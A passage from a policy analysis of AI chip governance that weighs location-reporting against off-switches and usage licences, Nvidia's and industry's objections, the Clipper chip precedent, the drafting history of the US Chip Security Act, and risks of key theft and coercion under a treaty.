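CSET expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but it also finds significant shortcomings that policymakers have not considered enough. Even imperfect leads are attractive given the scale of the smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. But the people who hold those chips have no reason to install reporting software now.

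CSET proposes letting companies try different methods before the government requires any one of them. It would also make a single body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales, so that a chip's failure to respond isn't overlooked because it has changed owners. An independent organisation certified by the US government would run the servers, because a company running its own might have a conflict of interest. This would answer the objection that Nvidia verifies its own products, at least for export control. A rival state would be unlikely to trust an organisation accountable to the US government, so a treaty would need a verifier chosen jointly by its members.

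### False reports and undeclared chips

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract a chip's private key. A treaty member could then leave a cheap computer in the declared data centre to answer challenges with the stolen key, and move the real chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Large fleets will be harder, since an error rate of only 0.1% would mean 100 misidentified chips each time 100,000 were checked.

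Inspectors can catch this trick without new technology. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 chips in a hall are fakes. Inspectors who open 60 of them at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one fake. They can also use the reports to target the halls with the most reported chips and those that have changed most since the last visit.

Undeclared chips are a harder problem, because nobody will notice a missing report from a chip they didn't expect to hear from. For treaties, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so the supply chain is comparatively easy to watch. A secret data centre may be difficult to detect, and several small ones can work together. The inspectorate would add a country's chip production and imports, subtract its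 exports and the chips it has verifiably destroyed, and compare the result with the declared inventory. Interviews and whistleblowers could help explain any difference.

The weak point is the starting figure. If a member hides 30,000 chips before the first count, later bookkeeping will balance without them. Off-switches have an advantage here, because an undeclared chip that needs a usage licence will eventually stop working, while an undeclared reporting chip will work for as long as its owner keeps it hidden. Neither design affects older chips that lack these features.

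### What the reports give away

CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks collect far less data than chip companies already do, since ordinary power readings could reveal a customer's training schedule. This is a good defence of location checks, but it is also a reason to worry about treaties, which would need some of those more revealing figures. A rival's intelligence service might learn from them that a laboratory had tripled its computing, or how many chips a defence ministry owned. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that governments could use hardware mechanisms to increase surveillance and suppress lawful activities.

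Designers can reduce what the reports reveal by adding up figures for a whole site, publishing them late, or reporting only whether a total is below a limit. Each method makes the evidence less useful. If reports arrive three months late, a violation can go unnoticed for three months. If they cover a whole site, a fall in one hall's activity can hide a rise in another's.

Remote reports may still be less intrusive for a military site. A location check can reveal a chip's general area without letting foreign inspectors into the building. They would then need to enter only when reports were missing or suspicious, although a member might fear that rivals would use doubtful readings as a pretext for visits.

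### Turning a reporting chip into a lock

A reporting-only chip already has a unique identity, a processor that checks signatures at start-up and a way to receive outside messages. To make the chip require a licence, the manufacturer could write firmware with a key holder's public key and a countdown. The chip would stop if no valid licence arrived within, for example, 30 days. The manufacturer would sign this firmware like any other update, so the chip would accept it. Rollback protection would prevent owners from undoing the change.

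The owner might find it difficult to refuse the update. Whoever runs the verifier decides which firmware versions pass. Nvidia, for instance, produces the reference values for its integrity checks when it builds new firmware, and one purpose of the checks is to confirm that chips are up to date. If the verifier's operator removed the old version from the approved list, chips still running it would fail every check, and their owner might face inspections or lose access to new chips. The manufacturer could also bundle the lock with a security fix that the owner badly needed.

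Supporters of hardware controls have discussed this combination themselves. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments could use location reports to find chips in export-controlled countries and deactivate them. They also note that some mechanisms might need only changes to firmware or drivers.

Nvidia says its reporting runs in one direction. According to TechRound, the company has given an assurance that its servers can't send new data back to a chip or switch anything off. Nvidia's statement against kill switches also distinguishes optional software that the user controls from a backdoor in the hardware. These assurances cover the monitoring service, but Nvidia also writes the firmware, which customers receive by a different route.

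Nvidia has released the Fleet Intelligence agent under an open-source licence (Nvidia, 2026), so customers can examine what it collects. But the agent runs on the server, and a countdown would be in the chip's firmware, so the firmware would need to be open too. An owner could then compile the published code and check that the result matched the signed update bit for bit. Specialists would have a chance to find a countdown before anyone installed it, but they could not find a switch hidden in the circuits this way.

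A treaty could also apply flexHEG's rule that several parties must sign each update, and keep old versions on the approved list for as long as their reports remain reliable. That would prevent one government from adding a lock on its own. But it would also slow urgent repairs, and a member that benefited from a security flaw could refuse to sign the fix.

Alternatively, a device separate from the chip could do the reporting. It could measure the chip's power use and copy its network traffic through a passive splitter, which cannot block the original signal. The device would send its reports through a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The hardware would therefore prevent commands from travelling back, without relying on a company's promise.

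Reports from a separate device over a one-way link are weaker evidence. Inspectors can't send the device a random challenge through the link, so it has to date its reports with its own clock or use random numbers that inspectors load on each visit. Location checks by timing won't work, because they need a live exchange. A device outside the chip also can't read the chip's internal meters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it difficult to identify a chip's work from measurements such as power consumption when a state is trying to deceive the inspectors.

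Even with a perfect data diode, the manufacturer could still put a lock in the chip's firmware. But that risk exists with any chip that accepts signed updates, including chips that report nothing. Reporting makes the risk worse mainly when owners must install updates to keep passing the checks, and when a hostile government can use the reports to choose which chips to target.

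## Why chipmakers and foreign buyers object to off-switches

In July 2025 the Chinese government accused Nvidia of selling chips that already had an off-switch. The accusation concerned the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export restrictions, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company. The regulator cited Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and asked Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor security risks", according to a notice quoted by TRT World (2025). A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal protections, usually without the owner's knowledge.

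The regulator gave no technical details. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and, according to Fortune (2025), unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia had mature technology to track and remotely disable its chips. Readers of Schneier's security blog post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) were doubtful. One pointed out that a shutdown command could not reach a Chinese server farm that blocked remote connections. The chips would instead have to stop by themselves whenever they lost contact, which customers would soon notice.

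The accusation did resemble what American supporters of chip controls had been saying. Earlier in 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who has designed computer chips, told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts agreed. Foster also wanted regulators to prevent chips from starting up if their owners lacked the proper export licence. This gave Beijing a reason to worry about the next generation of chips, though it did not show that the H20 had an off-switch.

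Nvidia denied the accusation, and a few days later it published a longer statement by its chief security officer, David Reber, in English and Chinese. The timing was awkward because the US government, which had halted H20 sales in April, had just agreed to let them resume. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Nvidia had said its revenue forecast would have been about $8 billion higher without the halt.

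Nvidia's H20 sales did not recover that autumn. The company described them as insignificant in the quarter that ended in October 2025, and blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China. It is hard to say how much the suspected off-switch contributed, because Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips anyway, and buyers had just seen Washington cut off the H20 for three months without any switch. China also had an interest in discrediting tracking, which would make it harder to smuggle better chips into the country. Still, the episode shows how a rival government can use even a proposal for an off-switch against an American company. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons as normal international practice, and Chinese experts warned of a huge blow to Nvidia's global business if the risks proved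 real.

### Nvidia's argument

In the August statement, NVIDIA argues that good security depends on several layers of protection, so that no single weakness can bring down a whole system. An off-switch in every chip would be a single point of failure, because anyone who learned to operate it could stop them all at once. The company lists products that use its processors, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars.

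This danger is greatest with remote disablement, because anyone who stole the key holder's private key could order every connected chip to switch off. Under offline licensing, the thief could keep forbidden chips running, but could stop other people's chips only by cutting off their supply of licences, which is slow. Quorum signing makes theft harder in both cases, but it doesn't prevent bugs, and a faulty licence check could halt every chip of one model on the same day.

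The danger is narrower than the list of products suggests, because proposals for off-switches cover the chips that train and run large AI models, not the graphics processors in game consoles and scanners. But a hospital that runs its diagnostic software in a rented data centre still depends on AI chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, warns that a shutdown could endanger lives if the systems that rely on the chips have no proper backup. Governments could reduce that risk by exempting hospitals or requiring backups, though every exemption would also give people a way to hide forbidden work.

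Nvidia also objects that an off-switch would be a permanent flaw beyond the user's control. It contrasts this with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor weaknesses disclosed in 2018, which governments and companies worked together to eliminate. Manufacturers can often correct such problems with software updates, but they can't rewire a chip after selling it. The objection is strong against designs like Petrie's, which spread the licence check through the chip's circuits, but weaker against a check in firmware, which the manufacturer could repair. However, a check that is easy to repair is usually also easier to remove, because an attacker who can replace the firmware can leave out the check.

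The problem gets worse as chips age. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law points out that older chips could keep their original vulnerabilities after the government updated its rules, adding work for security teams that already struggle with ageing products. Members of a 20-year treaty might have to trust locks designed before anyone knew about the latest attacks.

Nvidia calls the off-switch a "flaw", but an authority that wants to enforce a limit wants the switch precisely because the owner can't remove it. The company also compares a chip with an off-switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Its real complaint is that buyers would pay for the chips but someone else would decide whether they worked. That objection is reasonable for a customer who gets nothing in return, though a treaty member might see it differently, since it would gain the same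 power over its rivals' chips.

Part of the statement is about secret switches that work without the user's knowledge and consent. The main proposals for off-switches are public, and buyers would know what they were getting. But putting an official shutdown circuit in every chip would make a second, hidden way of triggering it much harder to spot, because an inspector could no longer treat the circuit's presence as evidence of sabotage.

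The last comparison in the statement is with phones. Some people defend off-switches by pointing out that phone owners can already locate or erase a lost phone remotely. Nvidia replies that those features are optional and controlled by the user. The distinction is sound. A switch that the owner controls is useful against a thief, but it can't enforce a rule, because a smuggler or a state that wants to break a treaty would leave it off.

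Nvidia has since moved some way from relying on optional software. Fleet Intelligence was largely opt-in until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require foreign cloud companies to use it, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. These customers will have to accept monitoring to do business with Nvidia, although the software still cannot stop their chips. Nvidia still objects to off-switches, but it can no longer describe all its monitoring as voluntary.

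### What the Clipper chip does and does not show

Nvidia cites the historical example of the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) developed it to protect calls from eavesdroppers while leaving the government a way to listen. Each chip contained its own secret key, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy, an arrangement known as key escrow.

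At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the key to that call, encrypted with the chip's own secret key. Investigators with legal authority could obtain the two halves of the chip's key and combine them to unlock the field and decrypt the call. To stop users from sending a useless field, the receiving chip checked a 16-bit checksum and would not work if it was wrong. The checksum was a short number calculated from the field and other data about the call.

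In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the checksum was too short. It had only 16 bits, so a computer trying random fields would find one that passed after about 65,536 (2^16) attempts on average. The call would then go ahead with strong encryption, but investigators who opened the field would find nothing they could use.

The flaw Blaze found in the Clipper chip let users keep the government from listening to their calls. It did not let outsiders listen, but critics of chip controls often describe it differently. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says that it "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", and Nvidia mentions "malicious parties" who could tamper with the system. The equivalent for an AI chip would be an owner forging a usage licence, which would be a problem for the licensing authority, not for lawful customers. Blaze's method would fail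 against a modern digital signature, because guessing one would take something like 2^128 attempts. Still, the NSA's experts overlooked a simple weakness in the part of the system meant to make users comply, and designers of chip controls could do the same.

The possible harms also differ. Spies who stole the escrowed keys could have decrypted recorded calls without the victims ever finding out, and nobody could have made those conversations secret again. An off-switch denies service without exposing secrets. Owners notice immediately, and a new licence can restart the chips unless they have destroyed themselves. But a stolen disabling key could do damage faster, closing data centres within minutes, whereas a stolen escrow key does no harm until someone uses it to read something valuable.

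In defending the Chip Security Act, CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison with the Clipper chip. It argues that location checks need only software and leave the customer's data alone, and that companies would run them openly, whereas Clipper was a classified government programme. These are good answers for a reporting system, but only the point about data applies fully to an off-switch, which may well need new hardware and always gives an outsider control over the chip.

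The comparison with Clipper is strongest on how customers respond. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that only one commercial phone included the chip. People who wanted encryption could get it elsewhere without giving the US government a key, and foreigners had even less reason than Americans to accept one that did. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives. CAIS Action Fund says that China cannot yet make enough chips to meet global demand, so a cloud company in Malaysia might dislike an American off-switch and still buy the chip. The US advantage would shrink as Chinese production grew.

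### Objections to any compulsory mechanism

Much of the industry's opposition is to measures that stop short of an off-switch. In July 2025 seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee to oppose the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips but no off-switch. They argued that nobody had tested the technology on a global scale or against people trying to defeat it. They said demonstrations in controlled settings could not show how it would perform across tens of millions of chips and servers, many already in use. They added that many data centres have intermittent internet access or none.

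The associations asked Congress not to pass any requirement until NIST, the US standards agency, had led a review of feasibility and technical standards. They also wanted Congress to give export enforcement agencies more money first and to treat technical mandates as a last resort. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) repeated the main objection. The association's president, John Neuffer, rejected "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms that were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips worldwide.

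The same practical problems have very different consequences depending on whether the chip reports or locks.

| Problem | If chips only report | If chips need usage licences |
|---|---|---|
| The system makes mistakes | An investigator follows a false lead | A lawful owner's chips stop |
| A data centre is offline | Inspectors visit, or the owner supplies an inventory | Someone has to bring in licences before the old ones run out |
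| There are millions of chips to manage | Some go unchecked for a while | Every chip needs a renewal on time |
| Foreign buyers lose trust | They fear surveillance | They also fear a shutdown |

CAIS Action Fund accuses the associations of setting an impossible test by opposing deployment and then citing the lack of it as a reason for doubt. It says working prototypes already exist on H100 chips. Since then, Nvidia has widely deployed Fleet Intelligence, and CSET has judged the cost of location checks feasible, so another review of whether such checks can work at all would add little.

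The request for testing still has some merit. Fleet Intelligence covers roughly 100,000 chips, which is about 1% or less of the total if there are at least ten million to track. Nvidia's customers also have little reason to attack a tool they chose to install, so the deployment is better evidence of the tool's reliability than of its resistance to cheating. The case for testing first is stronger for off-switches, which are much less mature, because a design error could cause the shutdowns that critics fear.

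The associations also point out that location checks miss Chinese companies that rent chips over the internet or send people abroad to use them. Export rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 deal with part of this problem. According to TechPowerUp, they require an export licence to ship advanced AI chips to any data centre that supplies large amounts of computing to companies in countries barred from buying the chips.

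The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that location checks could create new security risks. Hackers who found a weakness in them might learn where governments and armed forces keep their chips, or might disable the chips. The first risk is a real drawback of reporting, especially for military sites. The second depends on how engineers build the system. A separate program that only answers timed challenges would give an attacker little ability to disable a chip, but one that can change the chip's firmware would give much more. The centre also says that manufacturers would "in effect" install a kill switch, which overstates the bill. The bill asks officials only to study ways of limiting illegally acquired chips.

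CAIS Action Fund disputes the industry's argument about exports, saying that location checks would let the US government approve more sales to trusted partners. Without a way to track chips, it says, the government must either block sales to countries where smuggling is likely or accept that some chips will reach China. The same reasoning could apply to off-switches if a buyer would otherwise face an export ban. But a buyer who can already get the chips without a switch would gain nothing by accepting one.

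### Foster's account and the interests on each side

In November 2026, Rep. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could meet the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this" but said that Nvidia never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account.

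Foster sponsors the bill and is the only source for these conversations, so the account is weak evidence by itself. Other evidence supports it. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia has also made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which is better evidence than Foster's recollection because the company is now publicly relying on the technology. But all of this evidence concerns tracking, and Foster did not say that Nvidia considered an off-switch feasible or safe.

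Nvidia has also changed its account of how much smuggling occurs. In October 2026 it told MIT Technology Review that investigators and journalists had found only "insignificant diversion" of its products. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were bringing computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that the company had obeyed the export rules. By then Nvidia had announced its new tracking requirement. Bloomberg's reporters described this as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

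Nvidia earns money from a chip whether it stays in Malaysia or later goes to China, so effective tracking could cost it sales. CAIS Action Fund cites David Sacks, speaking as the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. It also cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. But Nvidia also risks penalties and tighter export limits if its chips keep reaching China, which may explain why it now accepts more monitoring than it did in 2025.

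The trade associations speak for companies that would have to pay for any new mechanism. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which is not a chipmaker, publishes the policy comments of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that signed the July letter. CAIS Action Fund sells no chips but campaigns for AI regulation, so it has a political stake in showing that controls would be cheap and harmless. These interests don't make anyone's technical claims false, but they are a reason to give Nvidia's warnings about off-switches more weight where independent engineers share them, as with stolen keys and hidden triggers, and less where Nvidia is only predicting lost sales.

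The objectors' fear that reporting will lead to off-switches has become harder to dismiss. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip and verification of that licence before the chip could connect. Foster has wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up since before the Chip Security Act existed. A foreign buyer told that the current bill forbids kill switches can therefore reply that one of its sponsors plans to propose something close to one.

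## How US chip-security legislation came to favour reporting

Lawmakers have rewritten the Chip Security Act several times since May 2025, and whether it forbids off-switches depends on the version. The first version gave the Commerce Department enough discretion to require an off-switch in every exported AI chip. Later versions removed most of that discretion and kept the location checks, but loosened them. All versions target smugglers and do not address states that have signed a treaty.

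### The Senate bill of May 2025

Senator Tom Cotton's *Chip Security Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025, would impose two duties that only produce information. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require location verification on advanced AI chips before their export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Companies with export licences would also have to tell the department promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

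A separate part of the bill gave the department a year to study further mechanisms, together with the Department of Defense. The study had to cover protection against tampering, ways to verify a chip's workload, and methods to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. It also had to estimate what each method would cost, how much it would slow the chips, whether it would create new vulnerabilities, and how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat it on a large scale.

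If the department judged any of these mechanisms appropriate, it then had to require them on exported chips within two years. An off-switch could therefore have become compulsory within three years of the bill's passage without another vote in Congress.

Critics noticed this quickly. In *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law took "modify" to mean either slowing a chip down or installing a kill switch. This is a natural reading, since those are the obvious ways to make a stolen chip less useful. Limiting modification to illicitly acquired chips would have reassured few buyers. Nobody knows at the time of sale which chips smugglers will later obtain, so the department would have had to put the feature in all of them.

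The study's purposes were also broad. Besides catching smugglers, the extra mechanisms could serve any national security or foreign policy objective the Commerce Secretary considered appropriate. The operator of a foreign data centre that had obeyed every export rule could reasonably ask whether a trade dispute might count. But the bill did not order the department to choose an off-switch, and the required analysis of vulnerabilities might have given it grounds to refuse. The critics were right that the bill could lead to off-switches, but that outcome was far from certain.

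### The rule on kill switches

By 15 July 2025, a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) dealt with the objection by adding a rule of construction, which is an instruction about how to read the rest of a law. The rule covered kill switches and geofencing, a feature that stops a chip from working outside an approved area. The draft came two weeks before China summoned Nvidia over the H20, so the summons cannot have prompted the rule.

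The draft also doubled the deadline for location checks to one year and listed several ways to meet the requirement. A company could use timed signals, regular audits at the customer's site, or certification by an American firm that it still controlled all the chips. Some chips might therefore comply without any new technology.

Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican behind the House bill, offered it as an amendment to that year's defence bill in August 2025, but it did not become law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical help and from industry feedback.

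Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the approved text calls for "periodic" audits, so a company could move chips before the inspectors arrived. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can come at short notice. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, also suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, but offers this only as an assumption. The point about audits is sound either way, and the Commerce Department could fix the weakness by requiring surprise visits in its regulations.

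Huizenga's latest public text, dated 28 June, is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would add the measure to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Under its rule of construction, the measure could not be read as directing the Secretary to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

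The bill says that it does not order the Commerce Secretary to require a kill switch. This is weaker than CAIS Action Fund's claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, because the wording does not prohibit the Secretary from requiring one. Another line in the same list preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law. A future Secretary who wanted kill switches could argue that those powers, or the bill's permission to require "enhanced" mechanisms, were enough to require them.

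An opponent could point out that the June amendment lists the purposes of those enhancements, which include detecting diversion, identifying smugglers' intermediaries and responding to industry feedback, but not disabling chips. The amendment also drops the open-ended reference to any foreign policy objective and the studies of workload checks and of modifying functionality. A court would probably find it strange to read the law as authorising kill switches when it specifically says it does not require them. The rule is therefore a serious obstacle to an off-switch, but Congress could have made it a ban by writing that the Secretary "may not" require one.

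Lawmakers also made two smaller changes to the limits between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier draft ruled out any requirement that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, while the later one rules out only those that would "meaningfully undermine" it. Since almost any added feature creates some risk, the first wording might have let a company challenge every mechanism. The earlier draft also excluded hardware-based location checks, while the later one excludes only those that need physical changes to hardware. Under the later draft, a chip could use the secure keys it already has to respond to a location check, but the department could not require a redesigned chip for that purpose.

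### Reporting becomes optional

The same rewriting also weakened the reporting requirement. The Senate bill required the department to make exporters report suspected diversion. On 3 March 2026, FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a Washington think tank, still listed mandatory reporting among the bill's main provisions. Under the June amendment, the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement, so the department could leave it out.

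If the department did include a reporting requirement, it would be better designed than the one in the Senate version. Under the June version, a company would have to report whenever its mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. A chip's failure to respond would therefore be a reason to investigate. The Senate version depended on someone obtaining credible information about a diversion, and an owner who unplugged a chip might never have generated any.

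| Provision | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required mechanism | Location verification | Anything that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory | Left to the Commerce Department |
| Study of workload checks and changes to function | Compulsory | Removed |
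| Further mechanisms the department finds appropriate | It must require them | It may require them |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | The measure does not direct the department to require them |

The June amendment also requires a study before the mandate takes effect. The department would have 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to propose, 270 days to publish draft regulations and a year to make them final. The mechanisms it recommends must be feasible and cost-effective and protect American technological leadership. The trade associations had asked for a review before any mandate. The amendment provides one, but it sets a deadline and does not wait for NIST to lead the review.

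The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also waive them if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were contrary to national security, and if its other powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips not covered by the rules. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. If the president signed the measure in this form at the end of 2026, the basic requirement would be due by the end of 2027 and the first study of enhancements by the end of 2028. The department could make those enhancements compulsory by the end of 2030.

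### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, every year, so lawmakers often attach measures to it that might not get a vote of their own. In mid-July 2026 the Chip Security Act was due to go into the Senate's version with two other bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. The other two were the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. The House passed its own version on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), and negotiators from the two chambers then had to agree on a single text.

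The last important holdout was Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. On 3 December, the day Huang testified to that committee, Scott signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills and needed only Scott's approval.

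In early December 2026, leaders in Congress had agreed on the Chip Security Act, but it was not yet law. Congress expected to release the final defence bill within days, and both chambers still had to pass it before the president could sign it. The exact wording matters because the agreement could in principle keep the Senate's compulsory reporting, the House's rule on kill switches, both or neither.

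### Nvidia's own requirement

Nvidia acted before Congress did. Its Fleet Intelligence requirement of 30 November 2026 applies to what it calls "non-US Neocloud providers". Neoclouds specialise in renting out AI chips, so the requirement excludes some foreign cloud companies and foreign firms that buy chips for their own use. When it described the requirement, Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a customer that refused.

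The software is part of a larger compliance programme. Nvidia said it would continue to send people to customers' sites to check that products were where they should be. It is also creating a national security team, led by a vice president for global intelligence, and the post of chief compliance officer, which will report to Huang and the board. It will apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote chip rental worldwide, and it supports a law to give those rules a firmer legal basis.

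The timing suggests that political pressure played a part. Huang was due to begin appearing before Congress the day after the announcement, according to ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026). Nvidia has now accepted for some customers roughly what the bill would require for all exported AI chips. The June amendment's list of acceptable mechanisms is broad enough that the Commerce Department might approve Fleet Intelligence, although Nvidia would then be checking its own sales.

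### From export law to a treaty

Conditions for an American off-switch were about as favourable in 2025 as they are likely to get. The United States would have controlled the switch, the chips would have been in other countries, and the declared targets were smugglers supplying a rival. Lawmakers still backed away from the idea within about ten weeks. A treaty would require more of them, because its other members would expect the same controls on chips in the United States. The June amendment imposes no requirements on those chips, not even reporting. The committee's unanimous vote also did not test whether Congress would let foreign inspectors monitor American data centres.

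The reporting that won this support is also much narrower than a treaty would need. When lawmakers dropped the study of modifying chips, they dropped workload verification as well. Congress has therefore shown that it prefers location checks to off-switches, but it has not endorsed the more intrusive reports that could replace an off-switch in arms control.

China's response is hard to interpret. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But the package also included restrictions on chip sales and chipmaking equipment, which give China much stronger reasons to object than location checks do. The Chinese government was also reacting to rules that a rival had written alone and aimed at China. It is unclear whether it would judge a mutual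 reporting scheme differently.

Lawmakers removed the off-switch after objections about security and trade. They did so without comparing how well the two designs work, and without any trial in which engineers tried to stop a state from using chips it already held. Their choice is therefore not evidence about which design would work better in a breakout.

Some of the bill's flexibility would be a defect in a treaty. The Commerce Secretary could vary the requirements by country, decide whether companies must report failures, and waive the whole scheme if foreign competitors gained ground. That may reassure American exporters, but a rival government would want reporting duties that no treaty member could relax on its own when they became inconvenient.

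## Whether the key holder could use a lock for sabotage or coercion

A state that accepts an off-switch has to trust that the key holder will not abuse it, that nobody will steal or destroy the key, and that the factory has not built a hidden function into the chip. These dangers mainly concern lawful foreign buyers and treaty members, since a smuggler has no right to a working chip.

| Danger | Usage licence | Remote command | Tamper response | Reporting-only chip |
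|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key holder turns on a lawful owner | Chips halt as their licences run out | Connected chips stop at once | Nobody can order a stop, unless chips need outside approval to restart or update | Chips keep working, though a dishonest verifier can make false accusations |
| An outsider steals the key | The thief can license any chip but can't stop one | The thief can stop every connected chip | The trigger has no key to steal | The thief can forge one chip's reports |
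| Someone destroys the key | Every chip halts for good once its licences run out | Chips keep working and nobody can switch them off | The trigger still works | One chip can no longer prove anything |
| The factory hides a function | Chips could ignore the licence check, or stop on a secret signal | Chips could obey a second, secret command | The trigger could fire on a secret signal | Chips could misreport their work, or stop despite having no official switch |

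### Withholding licences

Suppose country A signs the usage licences for 200,000 chips in country B, which has obeyed every rule. The two countries quarrel over tariffs, A stops signing, and B's chips halt. If an hour on one chip is worth about $2, B loses roughly $10 million of computing a day, or $3.5 billion over a year. A large state could bear that for a week or two, but the banks and hospitals that run on those chips might not.

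In Petrie's 2024 design, the chip's firmware checks the licences and each licence names a single chip, so the key holder could shut down one ministry's chips and leave every other customer's running. An honest authority needs the same precision to punish one violator without shutting down other customers' chips. Designers therefore can't remove the means of selective coercion without making lawful enforcement less precise.

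If A used remote commands to shut down B's chips, B could protect the remaining ones by disconnecting them, but only after the first had stopped. If the chips only report, A has nothing to withhold. As the verifier, A could still claim that B's figures were inconsistent and use the claim to justify sanctions. B could defend itself by publishing the signed reports so that other governments could check them.

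### Theft and destruction of the key

If someone steals a licensing key, the theft could go unnoticed for a long time, because a chip owner with forged licences can keep requesting genuine ones to avoid suspicion. The theft of a disabling key becomes obvious as soon as the thief uses it, but by then the chips are off, which is the failure Nvidia warned about.

Replacing a stolen licensing key is awkward even when the matching public key is stored in the chip's firmware. The manufacturer can issue firmware with a new public key, but owners who benefit from forged licences will not install it. Honest owners have to install it before their old licences run out, or their chips will reject licences signed with the new key.

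Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key exposes only one batch. The batches would have to be small, because 50,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. Smaller batches mean more keys, and the key holder has to protect and back up every one.

The number of licences also makes theft of the key harder to prevent. One of Petrie's calculations for the embedded off-switch assumes 1,000 licence-checking blocks per chip, a million chips and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. A key kept in an offline vault can't be used to sign licences at that rate, so it would have to sit in machines that run continuously and take requests from outside.

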